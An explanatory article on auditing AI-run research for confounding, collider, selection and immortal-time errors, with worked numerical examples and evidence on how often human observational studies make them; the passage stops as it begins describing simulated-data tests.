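# Auditing AI-Run Research for Confounding, Collider and Selection Errors

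## What confounding, collider and selection errors are

Confounding, collider bias and selection bias can each lead an analyst to a wrong conclusion about cause and effect, even when the data are accurate, the arithmetic is correct and the code works. The analyst might conclude that a harmful drug helps patients, or that one disease protects against another when the two are unrelated. Much of the theory comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, where researchers often cannot run experiments and must rely on existing records.

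AI systems now carry out research themselves, often with little human help. They assemble the data, write the analysis code, read the output and draft the conclusion. An audit of such research is a systematic check of the finished work, its code and its logs for named errors. Auditors need exact definitions of these errors because the same table of numbers can be sound evidence in one study and an artefact in another.

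### What research agents do, and how much of it

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and reports conclusions over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A causal error can enter at almost any phase. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records while building a dataset has made a choice about selection before the analysis begins.

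The volume is large. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour; before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the estimate was 35%, up from 13%. These averages hide a wide spread. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, along with OpenAI's warning that researchers may have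 changed what they hand over, so that the rise is not a clean measure of ability. (That warning is itself about confounding, or something close to it.)

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

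All of these figures describe work inside two AI companies, and they count activity or finished tasks, not correct causal conclusions. An agent can complete its task with working code and a well-written report and still be wrong about what caused what.

### Causal effects and causal graphs

A causal effect is the difference in an outcome between setting a treatment to one value and setting it to another. A treatment is anything someone could set, such as a drug, a tax or the learning rate in a training run. Greenland, Robins and Pearl call this way of defining effects the counterfactual or potential-outcomes approach. Each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers can observe only one of them, so they compare groups to estimate an average effect.

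The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two relevant quantities apart. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among cases that happened to have treatment x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set the treatment to x for everybody. For a yes-or-no treatment the average causal effect is

P(Y | do(X = 1)) − P(Y | do(X = 0)).

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign treatment by chance, so the "do" quantity and the ordinary conditional probability are equal as long as the analysis includes everyone who was randomised. Outside such experiments, the two can differ in size and even in sign.

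To work out whether they differ, researchers draw a causal graph, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Uᵢ)

Here Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and Uᵢ for random noise. To compute the result of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows that point into X. Whoever writes the equations can therefore calculate every effect in the model and simulate a dataset whose right answer is known in advance.

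Two variables can be associated because of any path that joins them, whichever way its arrows point. What matters is the kind of junction along the path:

- In a chain, X → M → Y, the variable M is a mediator. X and Y are associated, and holding M fixed removes the part of the association that runs through it.
- In a fork, X ← L → Y, the variable L is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. X and Y are associated even if neither affects the other, and holding L fixed removes that association.
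- In X → C ← Y, the variable C is a collider, a common effect. This junction creates no association on its own, but holding C fixed, or holding fixed something that C causes, can create one.

An analyst can hold a variable fixed, or condition on it, by putting it into a regression or by comparing only cases that share its value. Collecting data from only one kind of case has the same effect and is much easier to overlook.

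Pearl's backdoor criterion uses these rules to test a proposed adjustment set, meaning the variables that an analysis holds fixed in order to remove confounding. A set Z passes the test for the effect of X on Y if no variable in Z is a consequence of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths are the "back doors". When Z passes, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

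P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The reasoning is short. Setting X by hand cannot change Z, since X causes nothing in Z, and so Z keeps its ordinary distribution P(Z = z). Within a group of cases that share a value of Z no back door is open, so the cases that happened to receive x show what the whole group would have experienced under x. One then averages over the groups. The naive quantity has the same first factor and different weights:

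P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

When Z passes the test, confounding by Z is nothing more than the gap between those two sets of weights.

### A drug that seems to help

The standard example of confounding is that ice cream sales rise and fall with drownings because hot weather increases both. To see how large the error can be, suppose that 1,000 patients have the same illness, half of them get a drug, and doctors mostly give it to young patients.

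| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Old | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

In the pooled data the drug appears to add 20 points to the recovery rate. Among the young it costs 10 points, and among the old it also costs 10 points. Age influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, so the path drug ← age → recovery is an open back door. If age is the only common cause, it passes the backdoor test, and the adjustment formula weights each age group by its share of all patients, which is one half:

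- with the drug: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%
- without the drug: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The drug lowers recovery by 10 percentage points in each age group, but the pooled data show a 20-point gain because the treated patients are younger. Among treated patients, 80% are young, compared with 20% of untreated patients, and the young recover 50 points more often than the old whether or not they take the drug. This 60-point difference in the share of young patients, multiplied by the 50-point difference in recovery, adds 30 points to the drug's apparent effect. A larger sample would not correct the error, since ten million records in the same proportions would show the same false gain with a tiny margin of error.

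This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same case, with treatment and recovery split by age, to introduce a set of test questions for language models in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*.

The correct answer depended on the assumption that there was no other common cause. Identification means showing that an effect can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Estimation is the next step, in which the identified effect is computed, with its uncertainty, from a finite sample. If the doctors had also favoured patients with mild disease and nobody had recorded severity, no estimation method applied to this table would have recovered the effect. The proper response would then have been abstention, which means declining to give an effect because the data and assumptions do not determine it.

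### Two diseases that seem to exclude each other

Collider errors are harder to understand because the analyst creates them by looking only at a subset. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, diseases A and B occur independently, and each affects 10% of people. The hospital admits 75% of people with both diseases, 50% of those with only one, and 5% of those with neither.

| | In the population | Admitted |
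|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100 | 75 |
| Only A | 900 | 450 |
| Only B | 900 | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |

In the whole population, 10% of people have disease B, whether or not they have disease A. A researcher using hospital records sees 525 inpatients with A, of whom 75 (14%) also have B, and 855 inpatients without A, of whom 450 (53%) have B, so A appears to protect strongly against B.

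Inpatients without disease A must have been admitted for something else, most often disease B, whereas inpatients with A already had a reason to be admitted. Admission is a common effect of both diseases, and the researcher has conditioned on it by studying only inpatients.

How large the distortion gets depends on the pattern of admission. On the odds-ratio scale, which compares the odds of B with and without A, the ratio among inpatients equals the ratio in the population multiplied by

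(admission rate with both × rate with neither) ÷ (rate with A only × rate with B only).

In this case the factor is (0.75 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15, so a true odds ratio of 1 becomes 0.15. If the hospital had instead admitted a third of the people with neither disease, the factor would have been 1 and there would have been no bias. Conditioning on a collider can therefore create an association but does not always do so, and an auditor who finds it in an analysis still has to work out how much bias it caused.

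A file of inpatients does not contain the admission rates, but a researcher who knew them could correct the error by weighting each inpatient by 1 divided by their chance of admission. The 75 patients with both diseases would then represent 100 people, the 405 with neither would represent 8,100, and the association would disappear.

*Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts a real case of the same pattern. A prominent professor found a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy data, but a statistician and a physician showed with a small numerical example that different death risks alone could produce it. Dead patients are a selected group, as inpatients are. A teaching example in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes two hypothetical groups of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. One group reads all 10,000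 charts and finds a risk ratio of 1.0. The other saves effort by reading only the rheumatology clinic's charts and concludes that gout might protect against arthritis. An AI agent with a limited budget would have the same incentive to take that shortcut.

### Why adjusting for more can make an estimate worse

Adjusting for every variable on file is a policy that fails, though the drug example might suggest it. An agent can easily make this mistake because adding forty columns to a regression takes it no extra effort. Statisticians use the term "bad control" for a variable that an analysis should not adjust for.

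A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome, and adjusting for it hides that part of the effect. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment makes the drug look useless. If an unrecorded trait affects both blood pressure and strokes, blood pressure is also a collider between the drug and that trait. Adjusting for it then not only hides the drug's effect but also creates a spurious association between the drug and the trait, and therefore between the drug and strokes.

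Adjusting for a collider can bias an estimate even when the analyst has data on the whole population. Suppose an analyst has all 10,000 records from the hospital example and controls for admission using the adjustment formula. The gap is −38 points among inpatients and close to zero among everyone else, so the weighted average is −5.5 points. The unadjusted comparison correctly gives zero.

It would be convenient if the danger came only from variables measured after treatment. M-bias, so called because its graph can be drawn in the shape of the letter M, is the counterexample. Let everyone with disease A, and nobody else, start taking a drug that does nothing. Let everyone with disease B, and nobody else, suffer from fatigue. Last year's hospital admissions happened before anyone took the drug, and they correlate with both drug use and fatigue, so by a common rule of thumb they look like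 a confounder. The graph is

drug ← A → admission ← B → fatigue

and the collider in the middle already blocks this back door. Adjusting for past admission opens it, and the useless drug now seems to cut fatigue by the same 5.5 points. In practice the links would be looser. If 60% of people with A and 10% of people without it took the drug, and fatigue followed B in the same proportions, the false effect would shrink to about 1.5 points. M-bias is therefore probably a smaller worry in most studies than a confounder that nobody recorded, but it does rule out "adjust for anything that came before treatment" as a safe policy.

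Data alone generally can't show which variables are confounders. The same numbers in the drug table could come from a study in which a coin toss decided who got the drug, and the rows divided patients by attendance at a follow-up clinic instead of by age, with those who attended in the top row. In that study, 91% of the treated patients who recovered attended, compared with 53% of the treated who did not recover, 36% of the untreated who recovered and 4% of the untreated who did not. That pattern is believable if staff call treated patients back and healthy people find it easier to come. Attendance is then a collider, the pooled gain of 20 points is the true effect, and the loss of 10 points in each row is an artefact.

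So the same thousand records can support the conclusion that the drug adds 20 points or that it subtracts 10, depending on the direction of two arrows. When each of three variables is directly linked to the other two, every loop-free arrangement of the arrows can reproduce any table of their joint frequencies, so no statistical test can distinguish between the arrangements. Du and colleagues state the assumption their example needs, which is that the variable that splits the data is a confounder and not a collider.

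Data alone can sometimes point to a collider. In the full population of the hospital example, the two diseases are unrelated overall but related once we split people by admission. That pattern points to a collider if we can rule out effects that exactly cancel each other. Algorithms that try to learn causal graphs from data rely on such patterns. The clue disappears when the treatment affects the outcome, or when the data include only inpatients. Usually the deciding information has to come from outside the data. Someone has to know that age precedes the prescription and that a follow-up visit comes after it, or run an experiment.

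### How epidemiologists sort these errors

Epidemiologists encountered particular cases long before they had a general theory. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, described the hospital problem, now called Berkson's bias, in 1946. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* also calls it admission-rate bias and explains why it threatens any study that picks its comparison group from hospital wards. In 1979 the clinical epidemiologist David Sackett published a catalogue of dozens of named biases in analytic research, arranged by the stage of a study at which they enter. Today's bias checklists descend from the same idea. Such lists remind reviewers of known errors but give little help with errors that aren't listed.

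*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) showed that many biases that had seemed unrelated share one structure. Examples include badly chosen controls in case-control studies and patients who drop out of cohort studies for reasons connected with their health. In each case, the study conditions on a common effect of two variables, one of which is the treatment or a cause of it, while the other is the outcome or a cause of it. This bias can arise even when the outcome itself doesn't affect selection. In *Bias in the association between advanced maternal age and stillbirth*, for instance, the researchers count only pregnancies that last beyond 20 weeks. The mother's age affects early pregnancy loss, and so does an unmeasured factor that also raises the risk of stillbirth. The restriction therefore opens a path between age and stillbirth.

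The resulting classification has three parts, and Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, the field's standard textbook, give each its own chapter.

| Type of error | Structure | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A common cause of treatment and outcome stays uncontrolled | In the population, before anyone collects data |
| Selection | The analysis includes cases according to a common effect of treatment and outcome, or of their causes | When people enter, leave or get dropped from the data |
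| Measurement | The recorded value differs from the true one | When someone records the treatment, the outcome or a confounder |

Confounding and selection both destroy what epidemiologists call exchangeability, the condition that treated and untreated cases would have had the same average outcome if given the same treatment. A confounder causes bias unless the analyst adjusts for it, whereas a collider causes bias if the analyst conditions on it. Randomisation removes confounding, but it doesn't prevent selection bias when patients later drop out because the drug made them ill. Similarly, an AI agent that runs its own randomised experiments can still commit a selection error by discarding the runs that crashed.

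Measurement error belongs on the list partly because it can bring confounding back after an analyst has adjusted for it. In the drug example, age is the confounder. If clerks enter the wrong age group for one patient in five, at random, adjusting for recorded age gives a gain of 12 points, when the true effect is a loss of 10. The analysis still uses the right adjustment set and formula, so a reader who checked only the list of control variables would pass it. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this classification to AI agents in game scenarios that contain selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders.

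### Where collider and selection errors part ways

On the structural account, a selection error is a collider error made through the choice of cases. The two categories overlap heavily, but a collider error does not require selecting cases. The analyst who had all 10,000 records made one by adjusting for admission.

Selection can also cause errors without a collider. Suppose a drug works well in people under 50 and poorly in everyone else, and a trial recruits only people under 50. Its estimate is correct for that group but overstates the benefit for older people. Epidemiologists traditionally called this selection bias too, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes both this older meaning, which concerns how representative a sample is, and the narrower causal one. The distinction matters in practice because an estimate from an unrepresentative sample can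 still be correct for the people studied, whereas an estimate distorted by a collider describes no causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024, *Collider stratification bias II*).

The term "selection bias" has no settled definition. Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, defines it by comparing the association in the study population with the association among everyone eligible for the study, which covers cases that the collider definition leaves out. *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data* lists collider bias and selection bias as separate sources of error within one study. An auditor who counts errors by name will probably count some of them twice and miss others. It seems safer to record which variable the analysis conditioned on, at what stage, and what causes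 that variable. For causal claims, the relevant meaning of selection bias is the narrower one, which is error that arises because the cases analysed were included in a way that depends on treatment and outcome, or on their causes.

Selection of this kind can happen long before an analysis starts, which makes it hard to detect for any researcher, human or AI, who downloads an existing file. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* describes a study of whether gum treatment affects the risk of diabetes. The insurance database includes only people with both dental cover, which generates the treatment records, and medical cover, which generates the diagnoses. Being in the database is the collider. Because this is true of everyone in the file, no column records it, and checking the analysis code will not reveal it.

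Selecting cases also differs from selecting results, which means reporting the most favourable of several analyses or runs after seeing the results. Selecting results can produce a finding from pure noise even when the sample and the causal graph are sound. Repeating the study usually exposes this error, whereas repeating Berkson's study in the same hospital would reproduce its error because the cases would be selected in the same way.

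### Immortal time

One common error involves both selection and timing. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill and 200 of them die within ten days. On day ten, half of the 800 survivors start a drug that has no effect. By day sixty, a quarter of the people in each half have died. An analyst then compares everyone who ever took the drug with everyone who didn't. The treated group has 100 deaths among 400 people, or 25%. The untreated group includes the other 400 survivors, 100 of whom died, and the 200 people who died before the drug was offered. That makes 300 deaths among 600 people, or 50%, so the drug appears to halve mortality even though it has no effect.

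Immortal time bias is named for the first ten days, when nobody in the treated group could die, because anyone who died would not have become a treated patient. One can describe the mistake equally well as selection, since survival determined who could enter the treated group, or as misclassification, since the analysis counts ten days as treated time when nobody was taking the drug. *Chapter 9 Selection bias*, from an online epidemiology textbook, describes it as having a component of each. An auditor can catch the mistake without choosing between these descriptions by checking whether follow-up starts at the same moment for both groups and whether anything after that moment determined who was in each group.

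The fix is to start follow-up on day ten and compare only people who were alive then, which gives 25% in both groups. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* recommends the same approach for judging whether hospital care saves lives in an epidemic. For each day of illness, patients who entered hospital that day are compared with patients who were still alive and did not. This does not remove confounding by severity. The same care will look harmful where hospitals take the sickest patients and beneficial where extreme triage reserves beds for mild cases.

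## How often human researchers make these errors

An error rate for AI research is hard to judge without a human rate to compare it with, and no single human rate exists. In most observational studies, where researchers analyse records without assigning the treatment, nobody knows the true effect, so nobody can check whether the answer is right. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and it comes from randomised trials that tested the same question as an observational study, reviews that counted design flaws in published papers, and projects that gave many teams the same dataset to see how far their answers differed. Most of it is from medicine, mainly from studies of drugs.

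### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement between observational research and a trial concerns hormone replacement therapy, which relieves menopausal symptoms such as hot flashes and prevents bone loss. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors had come to believe that the therapy had other benefits, apparently including protection against heart disease. In a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, women on oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the coronary risk of non-users (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75), and women on oestrogen plus progestin had 0.66 times the risk. Chance was not a plausible explanation for the result for oestrogen alone.

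The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial of over 16,000 postmenopausal women. In 2002, after five years of follow-up, the investigators reported that women assigned to hormones developed coronary heart disease at a rate about 29% higher than women on placebo (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.63). The observational studies had implied a rate about a third lower.

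Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who choose a preventive treatment may also be healthier or better off in ways the records don't show. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, point to a different problem in an influential 1996 analysis by Grodstein and colleagues. That analysis compared women who were already using hormones, known as prevalent users, with women who were not. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting the therapy were less likely to be counted among the users.

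An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones, 10,000 similar women do not, and 1,000 in each group have vulnerable arteries. Only vulnerable women have heart attacks. In the first two years, 400 of the vulnerable users have one, compared with 100 of the vulnerable non-users. The therapy then stops making a difference, and one in ten of the remaining vulnerable women in each group has a heart attack over the next two years. A researcher who enrols everyone who has not had a heart attack by year two will see 60 heart attacks among the 9,600 remaining users (0.63%) and 90 among the 9,900 remaining non-users (0.91%), so hormones appear to cut the risk by 31%. Over the full four years from the start of therapy, users had 460 heart attacks and non-users had 190.

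Staying free of heart disease until enrolment is the collider here, since it depends on both the therapy and the woman's arteries.

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the data Grodstein's team had used, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, as a trial would. According to Hansford and colleagues, Hernán's team found an increase in risk similar to the one in the actual trial. Any lifestyle difference missing from the original data was presumably still missing, so the timing of treatment probably accounts for much of the original error, though some confounding may remain.

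Part of the disagreement may not have been due to error. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, notes that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and that later subgroup analyses suggested a different risk profile for younger women. The trial's separate oestrogen-only arm showed no significant increase in coronary disease. An auditor who marked all the older studies as simply wrong would be overstating the case.

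### Observational studies checked against trials

A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tried to estimate how often these errors occur by imitating randomized trials in existing records. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported on 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team wrote down the entry criteria, treatments, outcome and follow-up, then built the closest equivalent from three US insurance claims databases. They included only patients newly starting a drug, which avoids the prevalent-user problem. They matched patients on a propensity score, the estimated probability of getting one drug instead of the other given their recorded characteristics, and aimed to balance more than 100 of those characteristics between the groups. They registered every protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

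The unadjusted results show how much confounding the matching had to remove. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the unadjusted hazard ratio in the claims data was 0.57, which looks like a very large benefit. After matching, it was 0.82. The hazard ratio in the trial itself was 0.87.

To score agreement, the team checked whether the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. They also computed a standardised difference,

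z = (θ_trial − θ_database) ÷ √(σ²_trial + σ²_database),

where θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ² is its variance, and counted a pair as agreeing if z lay between −1.96 and 1.96. The table gives their results next to those of a much larger review from May 2026, in which Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, pooled 106 such pairs from 49 studies, 29 of the pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

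| | Pairs | Correlation of effects | Estimate inside trial's interval | Standardised difference within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| 2026 review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

Even unbiased studies would not score 100% on these measures. If both studies in a pair were unbiased and measured the same effect, the standardised difference would fall outside the limits 5% of the time. If they were also equally precise, the second estimate would fall outside the first one's interval about 17% of the time. The close imitations in RCT-DUPLICATE are therefore near the best result to expect from 16 pairs. In the 16 looser imitations, the correlation was only 0.53, and half the estimates fell outside the trial's interval.

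These rates may make observational research in general look more accurate than it is. Wang and Schneeweiss picked trials that claims data could plausibly imitate, and they separated close imitations from loose ones after the fact. Removing one or two outlying pairs also moved the correlation anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. For most of the imitations, the trial's result was already public, which makes it possible to keep adjusting an analysis until it matches. Registration protects against this, but only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had a publicly registered protocol. The cleanest evidence in RCT-DUPLICATE comes from only two trials, whose results were still unknown when the team finished its analysis. Both imitations agreed with their trials on every measure.

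But many of the disagreements were not causal errors. In five trials of asthma and chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their maintenance drugs when they entered. Stopping can itself cause flare-ups, and it has no counterpart in ordinary care. One of these trials, IMPACT, produced the only pair with significant results in opposite directions, 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the database. Three other trials started treatment in hospital, where claims data record no drug use. The database versions had to begin at discharge, so they included only patients who had survived the hospital stay, a selection problem caused by the limits of the records. *Design differences explain variation in results*, an exploratory follow-up of 29 of the pairs, traced a substantial share of the disagreement to those two features and to drugs whose effects appear late, according to the 2026 review.

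Cancer research seems to do worse. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, only 9 of 21 emulations both produced an estimate inside the original trial's confidence interval and agreed with the trial on statistical significance.

All of these studies set out to imitate a trial, which most observational research does not. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked at more ordinary work in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*. They collected 346 drug questions on which earlier reviewers had pooled randomised and non-randomised studies, and then separated the two. The results differed by more than chance would explain in 15.6% of the questions, where 5% would be expected if there were no real differences. The two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions in 37.6% of the questions, but had significant effects in opposite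 directions in only 1.2%. None of these numbers can be taken as the human error rate. The 15.6% could be too low, because the median question had two non-randomised studies and the samples were often small, so wide intervals could hide a good deal of bias. The 37.6% overstates the disagreement because it includes cases where one side had too few patients to reach significance.

### Counting design flaws in published papers

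Reviewers can also check a paper's design without knowing the true effect. In a sound design, each patient becomes eligible, is assigned a treatment and begins follow-up at the same time. If these happen at different times, the study can have immortal time bias or another selection error.

*Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data* (Nguyen, Engleton and colleagues, 2021) applied this check to studies in leading medical journals. *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments* (Yaacoub, Porcher and colleagues) used a random sample from all of Medline, the main index of medical papers. *Prevalence of Avoidable and Bias-Inflicting Methodological Pitfalls in Real-World Studies* (2022) covers a random sample of drug studies based on insurance claims. Its overall rate comes from the National Pharmaceutical Council's *Avoiding Methodological Faults in Real-World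 Evidence*. Researchers from the council took part in the study.

| Review | Sample | Papers with flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 77 studies of treatments, June 2018 to June 2020 | 25% at high risk of selection or immortal time bias; another 8% too unclear to judge |
| Yaacoub and colleagues | 200 drug studies, June to August 2022 | 70% with a possible bias: immortal time 42%, eligibility decided by later events 32%, prevalent users 24% |
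| *Prevalence of Avoidable and Bias-Inflicting Methodological Pitfalls* | Claims-based drug studies, January 2010 to May 2019 | Nearly 95% with at least one avoidable flaw: immortal time 57%, loss of susceptible patients before follow-up 44% |

The range from 25% to 95% mostly reflects which journals the reviewers examined and which faults they counted. Leading journals probably publish better designs. The 95% figure comes from a longer list of faults, including failure to adjust for age, sex, other illnesses or earlier medication.

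Missing confounders are harder to count than bad timing, because a reviewer has to know what the confounders are. Reports that ignore confounding entirely are easy to spot, and about a quarter of the 462 reports that Yaacoub and colleagues identified did not account for it at all. The team excluded those reports before assessing the other flaws, so the 70% covers only papers that accounted for confounding in some way. Among the 200 that remained, 88% reported which confounders they considered, but that figure does not show whether the lists were right.

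In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 9 of the 77 papers had "eligibility decided by later events". That figure comes closest to a count of studies that condition on a consequence of treatment. Hansford and colleagues give the example of a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both in stages, and included only patients who supplied follow-up data a year after surgery. If the type of operation and lasting pain both affect who responds, response is a collider, even though it never appears in the regression.

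How often does a flaw of this kind change the answer? Sometimes it changes it completely. Hansford and colleagues collect several cases:

- Long-term statin users appeared to have 0.23 times the odds of lung cancer. A later analysis that classified people by whether they started statins found a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer, in line with the trials.
- In a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. With the timing corrected it was 1.12, which was compatible with the trial.
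- Shorter chemotherapy for colon cancer appeared to more than triple the death rate, at 3.33. The corrected figure was 0.96, the same as in the trial.

These are teaching examples, and people choose teaching examples because the correction mattered. One of the flawed papers in Nguyen and colleagues' sample included a rerun with the wrongly excluded patients put back, and the result hardly moved. Nobody in these reviews measured how far each flaw had shifted its estimate. Since possible design biases turned up in 70% of papers, while trials and non-randomised studies differed beyond chance on 15.6% of drug questions, it would be a mistake to read a flaw rate as a rate of wrong conclusions. (The samples are different, so the comparison is loose.)

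### Many teams, one dataset

To count flaws, reviewers must know what a correct analysis looks like. Another approach is to give many teams the same data and question and see whether their answers agree.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A little over half of their estimates did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 overall conclusions: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said the data could not test it. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread.

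Disagreement over whether an effect is positive or negative implies a minimum error rate only if every team was estimating the same effect, which is doubtful. If they were, at least the smaller camp must be wrong. But two teams that answer different questions can both be right. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 study that gave an epidemiological question to several analysts, mentions an earlier exercise on football data in which sociologists later found four different readings of the research question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, wrote that the purpose of their own immigration study was not to identify which teams had successfully tested causality. The spread of results therefore measures how much a conclusion depends on who does the analysis. It could be wide because several answers are defensible, or narrow even though every team omitted the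 same confounder.

Even a few analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* cites two analyses of one surgical dataset that reached opposite conclusions, and a brain-imaging dataset that 70 teams analysed with divergent results. Researchers have since run the same kind of exercise with many AI agents on one dataset.

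### Why a repeated result can still be confounded

Agreement between studies is reassuring only about the errors that they don't share. Write the result of study i as

estimateᵢ = true effect + shared bias + noiseᵢ.

Averaging k independent studies of equal size divides the variance of the noise by k but does not reduce the bias they share. Pooling the hormone studies therefore produced a narrow interval around a protective effect that the trial did not find.

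Observational studies continued to link hormone therapy to fewer heart attacks after the trial. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers papers from 2000 to 2019, and its 47 observational studies gave a pooled estimate of 0.79 for heart attacks, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.84. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so some of the difference between the trial and observational results may be real, but we can't tell how much from the number of studies that agree. *Results of Observational Studies* compares findings from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running cohort, with those of trials. Papers from the cohort linked beta-carotene, omega-3 fats (in three separate papers), folate and oestrogen each to less heart disease, but the pooled trials showed no clear benefit from any of them. The cohort and the trials did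 agree on aspirin.

Rerunning code is an even weaker check. Anyone who reran the pooled analysis of the drug that doctors gave mostly to young patients would get the same false gain of 20 points. A successful rerun shows that the reported numbers follow from the data and the code, which helps catch fabricated or mistyped results, but it doesn't show whether the analysis should have adjusted for age. A failed replication doesn't prove a causal error either, because a small but well-designed study can fail to replicate through noise alone. So even if 90% of results can be reproduced, almost any share of them could be causally valid.

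Repeating a study can reveal bias when something in the design changes. Hernán's team changed the starting point of follow-up. The RCT-DUPLICATE team used control outcomes, for which it already knew what effect a drug should have. The results were as expected in 29 of 35 checks (83%), and confounding or another bias was a possible explanation for four of the six failures.

### Which figures can serve as a baseline for AI

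The flaw counts are probably the most usable baseline, if reviewers apply the same checklist to AI-written studies of the same kind, ideally without knowing who wrote them. The human papers had also passed peer review, and their authors had chosen to submit them. An agent's raw output has gone through neither filter, so comparing it with published papers favours the humans. All three samples end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which helps because the newer literature includes mass-produced health papers that may be partly AI work.

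The trial comparisons would be a fair test of an agent if it received the same databases and trial protocols as the human teams and was scored on the same measures. The target would then be about 75% agreement overall and 88% for close imitations. However, a language model may have read the trials' results during training. Human teams mostly knew the results too, but using trials that have not yet reported would make the comparison cleaner.

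Auditors can compare the many-team results with the spread of results from repeated AI runs on the same data and question, but neither is an error rate.

An agent's score on simulated data can be compared with human performance only if people take the same simulated test. An agent that gets 80% of simulated problems right has not beaten the 75% from RCT-DUPLICATE, because a simulation has an exact answer, while a trial has sampling error and may address a slightly different question. The drug literature is also a poor guide to experiments that agents run on other AI models, because the agent can usually assign the treatment at random. The more relevant human rate for those experiments would be how often machine-learning researchers discard failed runs or keep only the best one.

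## Tests on simulated data where the true effect is known

Trial comparisons, flaw counts and many-team projects all deal with questions where the true effect is unknown. In simulated data it is known, so researchers can ask language models causal questions and mark the answers exactly. These tests come closest to a direct count of AI's causal errors, but most of them use problems where the model has already been told the causal structure.

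### How the tests are built

The procedure is roughly the same each time:

1. The designers draw a causal graph.
2. They write an equation for each variable, which turns the graph into a structural causal model.
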